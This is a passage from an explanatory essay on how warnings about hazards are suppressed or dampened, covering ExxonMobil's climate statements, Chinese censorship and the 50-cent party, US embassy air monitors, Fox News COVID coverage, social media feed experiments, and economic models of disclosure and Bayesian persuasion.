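The rows in the table show different methods. Tillerson's remark contradicted the company's own modelling. The statement about global cooling was true, since some people had worried about it, but only about 14% of the scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling. The last row is an omission. The common aim appears in a 1988 internal memo, which recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The company's scientists had reported about as much uncertainty as independent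 scientists, and never enough to allow for the possibility that humans were causing no warming.

As with tobacco, the danger was public knowledge throughout. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published scientific papers that any climate scientist could have read. The company kept its internal briefings private, and few members of the public would have compared its scientific papers with its press releases. Journalists uncovered the internal documents in 2015, 38 years after Black's briefing.

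ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion. BNN Bloomberg's *Exxon's secret climate projections were highly accurate, study says* quotes a spokesman saying that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and reports that a judge sided with the company in one case. Two of the study's three authors have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But anyone can compare the forecasts with the temperatures, and they match well. People can still argue about how far the public statements were deliberate deception, and how much public alarm they prevented, which the study does not measure.

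### What Chinese censors delete

A government can remove a warning altogether. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested the common assumption that China's censors mainly deleted criticism of the state. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. The censors had removed about 13% of posts, mostly within a day.

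The researchers found 87 surges of posting and identified the event behind each one. They then compared the percentage of posts that censors deleted during each surge with the percentage they deleted on the same topic at other times. For events that might bring people together outside government control, such as protests, the deletion rate averaged 27 percentage points higher during the surge. It averaged 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. Censors were no more likely to delete scathing criticism of leaders than other posts, and they also deleted praise for the government if it concerned a protest or similar event.

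Some of those events involved serious hazards. In Jiangsu province, people posted about children with lead poisoning from battery factories, and said that hospitals were refusing to release test results. Villagers gathered at a factory to demand answers. Censors deleted a large share of these posts, but an announcement of new official rules on lead was among the events they censored least. A resident could therefore read that lead was a problem, but was much less likely to learn that other parents were angry about it. That matters because people often take their cue from their neighbours, as with radon testing in Ireland.

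The censors also deleted posts about a false alarm. After the meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation led to a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Like a higher threshold for alarm, deleting both kinds of post prevents some panics but also keeps warnings such as the one about lead from reaching people.

The researchers could study deletion fairly easily because they had saved copies of the posts, and censored pages often carried a notice that the post was gone. Their method misses posts that people were too frightened to write and posts that software blocked before publication, which may include the most sensitive ones. It would also miss a warning that a site leaves up but shows to hardly anyone.

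### Changing the subject

The Chinese government also adds posts of its own. People had long suspected it of hiring many commentators to pose as ordinary citizens. Journalists and most academics believed that these commentators, known as the "50-cent party" after their supposed fee per post, argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, could check this because an anonymous blogger had released the emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. The emails included copies of posts that workers had sent to the office to claim credit for them.

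The emails contained 43,757 posts, nearly all by government employees. In a random sample of 200, the researchers found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They used software to estimate that about 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. They estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China, a figure that depends on extrapolating from one district.

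The posts came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear unrest. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong authorities circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. calling the riots terrorism. By 8 p.m. they were reporting hundreds of new posts to the city government, on subjects like local economic development and the president's "China Dream". Such posts could bury news of the riots without anyone deleting it, because readers would have to find it among cheerful posts about other subjects. The emails document the tactic, but not whether it made anyone calmer.

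People online had been accusing one another of belonging to the 50-cent party, and King and colleagues examined 128 posts by the accused, who included a comedian and a blogger who criticised the government. About 65% of the posts were argumentative or taunted foreign countries, and only 5% were cheerleading. The public was right that a secret campaign existed but was looking for the wrong kind of post, so someone watching for aggressive propaganda would probably have scrolled past a tribute to a dead soldier.

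### When the truth is available but nobody looks

Removing censorship may not be enough to undo its effects. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and randomly assigned 1,400 students to either free access or the ordinary censored internet, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Access alone changed little, because students given only access hardly read any foreign news.

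Other students could also earn $2.50 per quiz for four months, as an incentive to start reading. Each quiz required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, these students kept reading after the payments stopped, spending 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students who had only been given access. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

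Their views changed too. Lantern reports that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured. These students became more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of the government's performance, and were more likely to report having taken money out of the stock market.

Yang told the American Economic Association that "we have to carefully think about the demand for information too." Students passed on little of what they learned, and the study's calculations suggest that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. Students in Beijing are not typical of China, and the study was mainly about politics and the economy, not physical hazards. Still, a society that lifted a ban on warnings could remain calm for some time because people had no habit of looking for them. The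 students who changed had been prompted to look, and many people now get such prompts from a feed or an AI assistant.

### Air monitors on embassy roofs

Air pollution in Chinese cities shows how much an independent measurement can matter. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Chinese cities' own air quality index left these particles out at the time. Anyone could see the haze, but the official figures often made it seem less dangerous than it was.

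US embassies in other countries later installed monitors too. In *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, Jha and La Nauze (2022) compared pollution in cities before and after an embassy began publishing readings, and with cities where none did. They used satellite estimates, which don't depend on the embassies' own readings, and found that the monitors led to a fall in fine particles of 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. It is less clear why the air improved. Masks and closed windows don't clean a city's air, so governments or polluters must have changed what they did, presumably because the readings made the problem harder to ignore.

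China set up its own national network of air pollution monitors in 2013 and 2014 and gave the public real-time readings. Cities joined in stages, so Barwick and colleagues, in *From Fog to Smog*, could compare cities that had the new information with those still waiting for it. Once a city joined, residents searched for information about pollution more often and made fewer shopping trips when the air was bad. The same amount of pollution also caused fewer deaths. The researchers estimated that the health benefits were worth roughly ten times the programme's cost or more.

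Chen and Yang's students had to look for foreign news, read it and decide whether to believe it. A pollution reading is a single number that people can check before they leave the house and act on. That may be why publishing the readings had such a large effect, although the studies differ too much to confirm it.

### How the truth came out

People did not uncover any of these cases simply by noticing that their news was too calm. Lawsuits brought out the tobacco files, and journalists found ExxonMobil's. A leak exposed the fabricated posts, and researchers detected the deleted ones because they had saved their own copies. In the embassy case, the evidence came from rooftop instruments. Public suspicion still helped, since somebody has to suspect a company before suing it or searching its archives. But suspicion alone did not show people what was missing, and in the case of the 50-cent party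 they suspected the wrong posts.

People can also learn about a danger without learning that someone has played it down. Scientists published evidence about smoking and global warming for decades before the companies' documents came out. The documents mainly showed what the companies knew, which matters for blame and for deciding whom to trust. The air monitors corrected people's view of the danger without anyone having to prove a motive. Good measurements of a hazard over time could therefore protect people against suppression that nobody ever identifies.

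We know about these cases because they didn't stay secret. Tobacco and ExxonMobil each took about four decades to come out, but that is a poor guide to how long such efforts usually last, because the known cases leave out any that are still hidden, including any that will never come out. Known cases probably also over-represent large organisations that wrote things down. The Zhanggong leak was so revealing because more than 200 government agencies took part and reported their work by email. An automated system with a small staff would produce fewer records that could leak.

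### The same playbook for AI

Several writers have asked whether AI developers might copy the tobacco companies' tactics. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum (2018) wrote that most doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, were honest disagreement. But he thought companies could exploit these doubts to avoid regulation, and that the tactic would probably succeed. His reasoning resembles the lesson of Weatherall and colleagues' model, that when evidence is uncertain, many sincere experts are on the reassuring side and a company needs only to promote them.

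*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways AI firms could obstruct knowledge of risks. A firm can influence which research takes place, as earlier firms did by producing biased research, or control who sees the results, as ExxonMobil did with private briefings. It can also influence how much people trust the results, as ExxonMobil did by attacking climate models, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all, as tobacco companies did by insisting that nothing had been proved. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI firms may have incentives to behave this way, which does not mean that they do.

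In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) adds that AI companies carry out a large share of AI safety research and have become much more secretive since 2020. Academics are not fully independent of these companies either. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had been funded or employed by big technology companies at some point. She also sees limits to the comparison, because some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) even accuses them of exaggerating future dangers to distract from present ones. The comparison is closer for social media. Kayser-Bril reports that in a 2026 court case over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products.

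Ezell and Bucknall's remedies include protecting whistleblowers, limiting what firms can keep confidential, moving risk assessments outside the firm and requiring certain experiments. The first two would help insiders speak out and documents become public, as eventually happened with tobacco. The other two would produce something closer to the independent measurements from the embassy monitors. These may be more necessary for AI than they were for earlier industries. Doctors could paint mice with cigarette tar without asking a tobacco company, and climate scientists could measure temperatures themselves. But much of the evidence about an AI system's risks comes from tests and records that its developer controls, so outsiders can often check those risks independently only if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

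## Does changing what people see change how worried they are?

In early 2020, two hosts on the American television channel Fox News gave similar audiences opposite accounts of the danger from COVID-19. Their shows, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, ran back to back, and each had about four million viewers a day. Tucker Carlson began warning about the virus in late January and continued throughout February. Sean Hannity mentioned it in late January, dropped the subject until the end of February, then played down the threat and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March he too was treating the virus as serious.

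This split is probably the clearest natural experiment on attenuation. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues measured its effects in *Opinions as Facts* (2022). They first used software to compare transcripts from 2019, before the virus, and found that the two hosts had covered much the same topics in much the same way. For 2020, they paid people to read each episode's transcript and judge whether it presented the virus as likely to kill or seriously sicken many Americans. Carlson scored highest of the Fox evening programmes for almost the whole period, and Hannity scored lowest.

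In April 2020 the researchers asked 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or over when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus. Compared with viewers of other Fox programmes, Hannity's viewers had done so four to five days later and Carlson's three to four days earlier. The early changes were mostly washing hands more often, keeping a distance and avoiding large events. The researchers asked about action, not worry, but alarm includes a readiness to act.

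The survey can't establish that the programmes caused the difference. People who did not want to worry may have preferred Hannity, and some respondents may have misremembered dates.

### Separating a programme from its audience

To get closer to cause and effect, Bursztyn and colleagues compared counties by how much more people in their television market watched Hannity than Carlson. Counties where this gap was one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between markets, had 4% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. The researchers adjusted for age, income, health care, politics and the local popularity of Fox News, but counties that prefer Hannity could still differ in unmeasured ways.

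The researchers therefore looked for viewers who saw Hannity more or less by accident. Some people turn on the television at a certain hour and watch whatever their usual channel is showing. To predict how many of them would end up watching Hannity, the researchers multiplied the share of households watching other channels when his programme was on by Fox's share of the audience at other hours. The table shows this calculation for four invented places.

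| | 40% of households watching TV at that hour | 60% watching |
|---|---|---|
| Fox has 5% of the audience | 2% | 3% |
| Fox has 15% of the audience | 6% | 9% |

Watching television late might affect infections directly, since people at home aren't in bars, but that effect should be the same whether or not Fox is popular in an area. From the left column to the right, the share of accidental viewers rises by one percentage point in the first row and three in the second, and the method relies on that two-point difference. It fails if late viewing in places where Fox is popular is correlated with some other cause of infection.

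With this method, the same gap in viewing meant 26% more deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April. The hosts' coverage differed most in mid-February. The difference in viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths after another two. This sequence fits an effect of the coverage, and a fixed difference between counties would not produce it.

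The gap between the 4% and 26% estimates is uncomfortably large. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the lower figure as a plausible minimum, and suggest that errors in the viewing data and a stronger effect in older counties might explain the higher one. When they left out five states with large early outbreaks, the higher estimate fell slightly and was only weakly significant.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) was not persuaded by the first version of the study. In *Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic*, he invented a parody in which economists use book sales to prove that following certain professors on Twitter is deadly. He wrote in the discussion below it that many things influence behaviour, and that researchers must show that their method has isolated one of them. He had not reviewed the study in detail and allowed that it might be right. One of his readers objected that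 the data do not show whether the people who fell ill had watched either programme. The study's conclusion does not require that they had, because a careless viewer can infect someone who never watches Fox.

Fox News called the study "reckless and irresponsible" in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Counties Where Hannity Viewers Outnumber Tucker Carlson’s Have Had More COVID-19 Deaths*. A spokesperson said the researchers had ignored repeated warnings by Hannity between 27 January and 26 February, including an interview with Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist. Word counts from the transcripts are evidence against most of this, since they show that Hannity did not discuss the virus for most of February.

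The study is hard to apply to suppression mainly because it has no neutral baseline. Both hosts were outliers, so the difference in deaths reflects both one host playing the virus down and the other warning unusually early. For much of February, Fauci and many news outlets suggested that the country would probably contain the virus, so Hannity's silence then was close to expert opinion, although his dismissals in early March were not.

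Later in 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether people look for better information when more depends on it. They recruited about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC. Each viewer could win a gift card for guessing an economic or COVID-19 statistic correctly, and could first watch a clip from a news or an opinion programme. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose opinion. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

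### Experiments on feeds

Researchers can change people's feeds at random, which avoids the problem that different people choose different hosts. The first large test became notorious because Facebook had not told users they were part of it. In 2012 the company hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Users wrote slightly fewer negative words when they saw fewer negative posts, and slightly more when they saw fewer positive ones.

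During the 2020 US election, Facebook's owner Meta and academics tried larger changes, which Iyer (2023) summarises in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In one experiment, users saw the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. Other researchers have since worked without the platforms' help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down on X (formerly Twitter). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on three platforms.

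| Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer positive or fewer negative posts | 689,003 | 1 week | The share of emotional words in users' own posts moved by 0.1 percentage points or less |
| Facebook and Instagram: newest posts first | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation, political participation or news knowledge |
| X: hostile political posts moved down or up | 1,256 | 1 week, after 3 unaltered days | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 or fell by 2.5 points out of 100 |
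| X: ranked feed instead of newest first | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Policy priorities became 0.11 standard deviations more conservative |
| Facebook, X and Reddit: five new rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations |

These effects are small. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and a shift of 0.11 to the 54th. Most of the results in the table concern political attitudes, and none measures how worried people were about a particular danger, so they are only indirect evidence about alarm.

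Piccardi and colleagues came closest to measuring emotion directly, by asking short questions inside the feed. Participants whose feeds contained 91% less of the hostile material rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower, but they did not rate themselves any calmer. The differences in emotion had disappeared by the end-of-study survey. About 74% of all participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. So people can fail to notice a change that is altering their mood, at least for a week.

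Gauthier and colleagues asked people to rank political issues, which is a little closer to measuring concern about dangers. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. However, someone can want action on crime without being afraid of it. The result also comes from only the 1,206 people who had already chosen the chronological feed, and they may react differently from others.

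Switching off the ranked feed did not reverse the effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, mostly those of conservative activists, which then kept appearing in the chronological feed. A feed that steered people towards soothing accounts could have a similar lasting effect, and an experimenter who turned it off might find no change and wrongly conclude that the feed had never had an effect.

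In another of the 2020 experiments, Facebook users who were no longer shown reshared posts saw less political news. Iyer reports that they also knew less about current events, although the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole. If the loss is real, it is a mild example of a weakened danger signal, because people often warn each other by resharing posts.

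After the election, while the 2020 experiments were still under way, Meta made temporary emergency changes to the ranked feed to counter false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group, which still used the ranked feed. The published study had not accounted for the changes, so readers could overestimate how well Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

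Facebook had said publicly that it was changing its algorithm, and Meta says it was open about the measures. But according to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not discussed the change widely. Specialists studying the feed still published without accounting for an announced change, and an unannounced one would be easier to miss.

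### TikTok and criticism of China

Researchers have studied TikTok to find out whether an owner has already slanted a feed. The Network Contagion Research Institute, based at Rutgers University, carried out the best-known studies when the Chinese company ByteDance owned the app. Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025) later published the work in a journal as *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users’ beliefs*.

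According to Net Influencer, the researchers created 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as American teenagers. They searched for subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and examined the first 300 videos from each search. TikTok returned far less critical material than the other two. Its users also gave critical videos more likes and comments than favourable ones, so a ranking based on those reactions should have shown more criticism.

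That comparison is suggestive but leaves other explanations open. KQED's *TikTok Stacking Algorithms in Chinese Government's Favor, Study Claims* reports the institute's view that much of the favourable content came from state-linked media and influencers, such as travel vloggers in Xinjiang, where China has imprisoned more than a million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. A large number of cheerful travel videos could crowd out criticism without TikTok's engineers doing anything, much as fabricated posts can crowd out news of a riot. TikTok called the research flawed and said that fake accounts behaving in a prescribed way do not reproduce what real users see.

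The researchers also surveyed 1,214 American adults. Heavier TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record and were keener to visit the country. In an earlier report, the institute, NCRI, put the difference in favourable attitudes at roughly 50% between people who spent more than three hours a day on TikTok and people who did not use it, and called the pattern possible "psychological manipulation". The survey alone can't support that reading, because people troubled by China's human rights record have a reason to avoid a Chinese app, so heavy users would think better of China even if the videos had no influence. The researchers allowed for demographics and time spent on other platforms, but not for what people thought of China before they joined.

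Reassuring people about a foreign government is different from reassuring them about a danger to themselves. Chinese regulations from 2022 may be more relevant evidence. According to NASK's *Algorithm Manipulation Chinas Image on TikTok as Seen by Polish Users* (2026), they require recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy" in line with official messages. The regulations apply to services inside China, where ByteDance runs Douyin, a separate app from TikTok. A regulator there can therefore order a feed to be upbeat, regardless of what its users would click on.

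### What engagement rewards

Most feeds outside China have the opposite bias. Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, used to test several headlines for the same story on different readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 22,743 of these experiments, covering about 105,000 versions. They found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and that positive words lowered it.

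Upworthy displayed its headlines 370 million times and readers clicked on them about 5.7 million times, or 154 clicks per 10,000 displays. One more negative word in a headline would add three or four clicks per 10,000. A reader would never notice this, but an editor who always keeps the winning headline will drift towards gloomier ones, even without wishing to frighten people. In the same data, words expressing sadness increased clicks while words expressing fear slightly reduced them, so gloomier headlines are not necessarily more alarming.

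The experiments on X also suggest that feeds don't simply reward alarm. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Gauthier and colleagues found that about 27 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed came from news organisations, compared with only 11 in the ranked feed. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27 per 100, compared with 22) and from entertainment accounts (52, compared with 42).

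Ranking for engagement should therefore raise alarm about dangers that make people click, such as crime or the other party, and may lower alarm about other dangers. In the town with the contaminated wells, a local reporter's article about solvent levels would have to compete with celebrity gossip and furious posts about immigration. Few residents might see it, even if nobody at the company wanted to keep them calm. People already neglected radon before feeds existed, and nothing in these results suggests that feeds would draw more attention to it.

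A feed that dampened alarm about all dangers, including vivid ones, would go against the incentives that most platforms now have. Its owner would have to optimize it for something other than engagement, such as fewer complaints, or intervene deliberately, as Meta did after the 2020 election. Meta was trying to reduce false alarm about voter fraud, but a company could use the same controls on a well-founded warning.

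Suppression by feeds might not cost the company much. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted and liked things, although there could have been an effect too small for their sample to detect. So current incentives make this suppression less likely, but they would do little to stop an owner who wanted it.

### From one person's feed to everyone's

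Each feed experiment changed what a small share of users saw, for six months at most, while most people around them kept their usual feeds. Suppression would involve changing most people's feeds for years. Its effects could be much larger, because people also learn about dangers from one another.

Suppose a calmer feed lowers a resident's worry by 2 points out of 100 when nobody else's feed changes, and her worry also falls by 0.8 points for every point that average worry around her falls. An experiment on her alone will find an effect of 2 points. If everyone gets the calmer feed, average worry falls by 2 points. That drop lowers it by another 1.6 points, then another 1.28, and so on. The total is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 points, five times what the experiment found. Even a company that kept a holdout group off the calmer feed for years would miss most of this effect, because the people in that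 group would have calmer neighbours too.

The multiplier can also make the loss smaller. If journalists and campaigners issued enough extra warnings to restore half a point of worry for each point lost, the total loss would be 2 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 1.3 points.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, has tried to estimate how much larger social media's total effect on political polarisation is than the effect measured in experiments. *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* notes that three of the 2020 experiments found effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while hostility between American parties has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But the experiments reduced users' exposure to political content by only about 15%, didn't change what their friends and family saw, and took place after Facebook had already cut back partisan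 material. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect is 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would measure, which would be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations if the measured effect were 0.03.

He has other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. His multiplier is a judgement about polarisation, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for worry about a danger.

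Short experiments can also overestimate the effect of changing a feed. The drop in anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured had faded by the end-of-study survey, and people might get used to a calmer feed within weeks. No company is likely to remove 91% of any kind of political post. Gauthier and colleagues studied active users of X and expect smaller effects on people who seldom open it. Facebook may also supply only a small part of what a person hears, as Iyer notes, so even a drastic change to the feed can leave her other sources of information unchanged.

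The Fox study avoids some of these problems because it measures infections across whole counties, including those that spread beyond the audience. Its effects came from a difference in coverage that lasted about six weeks. Hannity changed his tone in March, once the epidemic had become hard to dismiss, and the estimated effect on cases then began to decline. A slower danger, such as a solvent that takes decades to make people ill, would not so quickly force a change in what a host says or a feed shows.

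## Can people infer danger from what they are not told?

A resident who knows that her feed leaves things out can allow for it, unlike the unsuspecting policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model. If the water company has test results but doesn't release them, she might infer that they are bad, since it would have announced good ones. Economists have worked out when this reasoning defeats attempts to hide bad news, and experimenters have tested how many people reason this way.

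### How silence can give bad news away

Under the right conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding a defect. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. He may withhold information but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number.

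Economists call this unravelling. Suppose the solvent level in the town's water is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 units. The company knows the level, can prove it and wants residents to think it is low. If residents take silence to mean the average level, 20, a company with a level of 0 or 10 gains by publishing. Silence then implies 20, 30 or 40, which average 30, so a company at 20 publishes too. The remaining levels, 30 and 40, average 35, so a company at 30 also publishes. Only a company at 40 has no reason to publish, so residents who have followed the reasoning can infer from silence that the level is 40.

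Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

The argument needs several assumptions, and each can fail in the town.

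| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Residents know that the company has the information. | The company may never have tested for the solvent, and its silence would look the same. |
| The company can prove good news cheaply. | Nobody can cheaply prove that water contains nothing harmful at all. |
| The company doesn't lie, or residents can catch it if it does. | Residents can't test the water themselves. |
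| Residents know what the company wants them to believe. | They may have no idea whether the owner of a feed wants them calm. |
| Residents can take in everything the company might tell them. | The results fill a 300-page appendix. |
| Residents notice the silence. | They have never heard of the solvent. |

Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes the first assumption to an extreme, because the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Likewise, a resident who sees three reassuring items about her water should assume that the unseen items are no more reassuring than the weakest of the three. This assumption keeps her from being fooled, though she still learns less than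 she would from the full results.

For most dangers, the second assumption causes the most trouble. Unravelling works because a company with clean water can prove it and so distinguish itself from the others. News rarely provides such proof of safety. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) points out that newspapers hardly ever print headlines such as "No terror attack in Afghanistan today." The absence of news about a place can therefore mean either that nothing is wrong there or that someone has hidden the problem.

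### How much should silence reassure?

Suppose a danger has a 0.30 chance of being real, and a channel such as a feed reports 20% of real dangers and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 cases, 300 dangers are real. The channel reports 60 of them and is silent about the other 240, as well as in the 700 safe cases. When the channel is silent, the chance that the danger is real is 240 ÷ 940, or about 0.255, only a little below 0.30.

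A listener who wrongly believes that the channel reports 90% of real dangers expects it to leave out only 30 of the 300. After silence, she correctly calculates from that belief that the chance of danger is 30 ÷ 730, or 0.041.

A listener's average belief over all 1,000 cases combines her certainty after each of the 60 reports with her belief after each of the 940 silences. For the listener who trusts the channel too much, the belief after silence is 0.041, so the average is (60 × 1 + 940 × 0.041) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.10.

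| Listener | Belief after silence | Average belief over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the channel reports 20% of real dangers | 0.255 | 0.30 |
| Thinks that it reports 90% | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| Never thinks about the silence | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The well-informed listener's average belief is exactly the 0.30 she started with, because reports raise her belief, silences lower it, and the two effects cancel out. This is true for anyone who understands the channel, however few dangers it reports. The average falls below 0.30 only if the listener overestimates the share of dangers that the channel reports.

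In the last row, someone who never thinks about the silence ends up slightly too worried, because warnings alarm her and their absence never calms her. In this example, alarm falls because people believe that "if something were wrong, I would have heard." An owner who wants people calm therefore has reason to build a reputation for thorough warnings while giving few.

Blanket distrust doesn't solve the problem either, because it can make people overestimate danger. If a channel reports 90% of dangers but a listener thinks it reports 20%, her average estimate of the probability of danger will be about 0.46, well above the true probability.

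These averages include the safe cases, so they don't show how well the listener does when she is actually in danger. The well-informed listener's average belief that there is danger is only 0.40 in the 300 dangerous cases, and 0.255 in the 700 safe ones. Full evidence would have brought these to 1 and 0. Understanding the filter keeps her from being too calm on average, but she still misses most of the warnings she needed.

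### A filter that everyone knows about

An owner may care more about what people do than what they believe. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can change another person's actions by controlling her information, even if she knows he is doing it.

In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she would acquit everyone, and with complete evidence she would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds, but he chooses which tests to run and which experts to question. The investigation that wins him the most convictions incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. An incriminating result then implies a 50% chance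 of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The same method can keep people calm. Suppose a danger has a 60% chance of being real and people take precautions only if they think the chance is above 50%. They always take precautions if they learn nothing more, but only 60% of the time if they learn whether the danger is real.

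A designer who wants people to act as little as possible can use a filter that never raises a false alarm and reports one real danger in three. In 1,000 cases, 600 dangers are real and the filter reports 200 of them. The 800 silent cases include 400 real dangers and 400 safe cases, so after silence people put the chance of danger at exactly 0.50. That isn't above their threshold for acting, so they take no precautions in 80% of all cases, including two-thirds of the real dangers. If the filter reported any fewer dangers, their estimate after silence would rise above 0.50 and they would act in every case.

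Yet their average belief is still 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when people know the filter and reason correctly, their average belief after receiving information must equal their belief before it. The designer can therefore prevent action even when people judge the filter correctly, but he can lower average alarm only if they misjudge it. A pollster who asked people how likely the danger was would find the same average as before, even though the share taking precautions had fallen from everyone to one in five.

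How far a known filter can suppress action depends on the threshold, which is how strongly people must believe in the danger before they act. All safe cases are silent, and people stay calm only if safe cases make up a large enough share of the silent ones. The largest possible share of calm cases is therefore (1 − starting belief) ÷ (1 − threshold). A starting belief of 0.60 gives the following results.

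| People act if the chance of danger is above | Share of real dangers the filter must report | Share of cases in which people stay calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 42% |

With no filter, people would learn the truth and stay calm in 40% of cases. The designer can barely raise that share if residents will buy bottled water at a one-in-twenty chance of contamination. He can raise it much more if their only protection is to move house, because most people would want strong evidence before moving. If people initially think the risk is too low to act on, he can say nothing, since they already behave as he wishes.

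Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer chooses the filter openly and can't conceal a result once he has it. The water company would find it hard to meet this assumption, because it would prefer to stay silent whenever it discovered a real danger. If residents expected it to do so every time, its silence would leave their estimate of the probability of danger at 0.60, and they would act. To keep them calm, it must convince them that it reports a third of the dangers it finds. A feed with a fixed, public ranking rule might make that promise believable, but a press officer who decides case by case could not. Owners can often change a feed's rules without telling anyone, so most feeds don't meet the assumption.

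### Do people draw the right conclusion?

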